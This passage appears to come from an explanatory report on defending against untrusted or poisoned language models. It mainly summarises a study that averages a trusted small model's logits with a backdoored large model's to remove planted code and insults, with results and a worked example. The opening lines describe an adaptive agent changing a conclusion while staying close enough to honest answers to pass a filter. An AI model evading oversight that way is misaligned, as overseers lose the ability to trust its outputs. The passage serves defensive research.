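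The researchers tested the defences against an agent that didn't adapt to them. An agent that knew about the filter could try to change the conclusion while staying close enough to the honest answers to get through.

### Averaging a trusted small model with an untrusted large one

In an earlier experiment, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) combined two models with a formula, so there was no final model for either to influence. *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model* averaged the logits of an untrusted large model and a trusted smaller one at every token. The result is a logarithmic pool, so a token needs some support from both models to remain likely.

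The researchers created the untrusted models by further training a 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama model on 300 pieces of code that stood in for copyrighted work, and a Llama 2 model of the same size on 300 questions and phrases with insulting replies. The trusted models were the 7-billion-parameter versions without this extra training.

The table shows the results at a low sampling temperature of 0.2, which makes a model strongly favour its most likely tokens. The code-copying score counts outputs that repeat at least eight consecutive tokens of the planted code. The insult score measures word-for-word overlap with the planted replies. LogiQA tests logical reasoning.

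| Weight on the untrusted model | Code-copying score | Coding problems solved on the first try | Insult score | LogiQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.185 | 34.5% | 62.9 | 40.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.115 | 33.1% | 59.1 | 38.9% |
| 0.6 | 0.024 | 32.2% | 43.5 | 36.3% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 31.7% | 9.9 | 35.2% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 31.1% | 0.4 | 30.7% |
| 0 | 0 | 30.0% | 0.3 | 27.0% |

At a weight of 0.4, the pool no longer copied long stretches of the planted code, and its insult score was 84% lower than the untrusted model's. It kept more than half of the larger model's advantage in logical reasoning, but only about two fifths in coding.

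The insult score falls sharply as the weight on the untrusted model drops from 0.6 to 0.4. To see how this can happen, suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the untrusted model gives the harmful one a probability of 0.99 while the trusted model gives it 0.01. With a weight of 0.6 on the untrusted model, the logarithmic pool gives the harmful token a probability of 0.71 before any temperature adjustment. A temperature of 0.2 multiplies the difference between the logits by five, which raises the probability to 0.99. With a weight of 0.4, the same calculation gives 0.01. The safe weight therefore depends on the probabilities each model assigns, and a small change in the weight can greatly change how likely the harmful token is.

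The experiment also relied on knowing which model to trust. If the small model had learned the same harmful material, both models would have been likely to produce it, and averaging would not have removed it. Li, Liu and colleagues avoided this by planting the material only in the large model. They point out that public small models often learn from web data similar to that used for large ones, so a user would need a small model with carefully checked training data.
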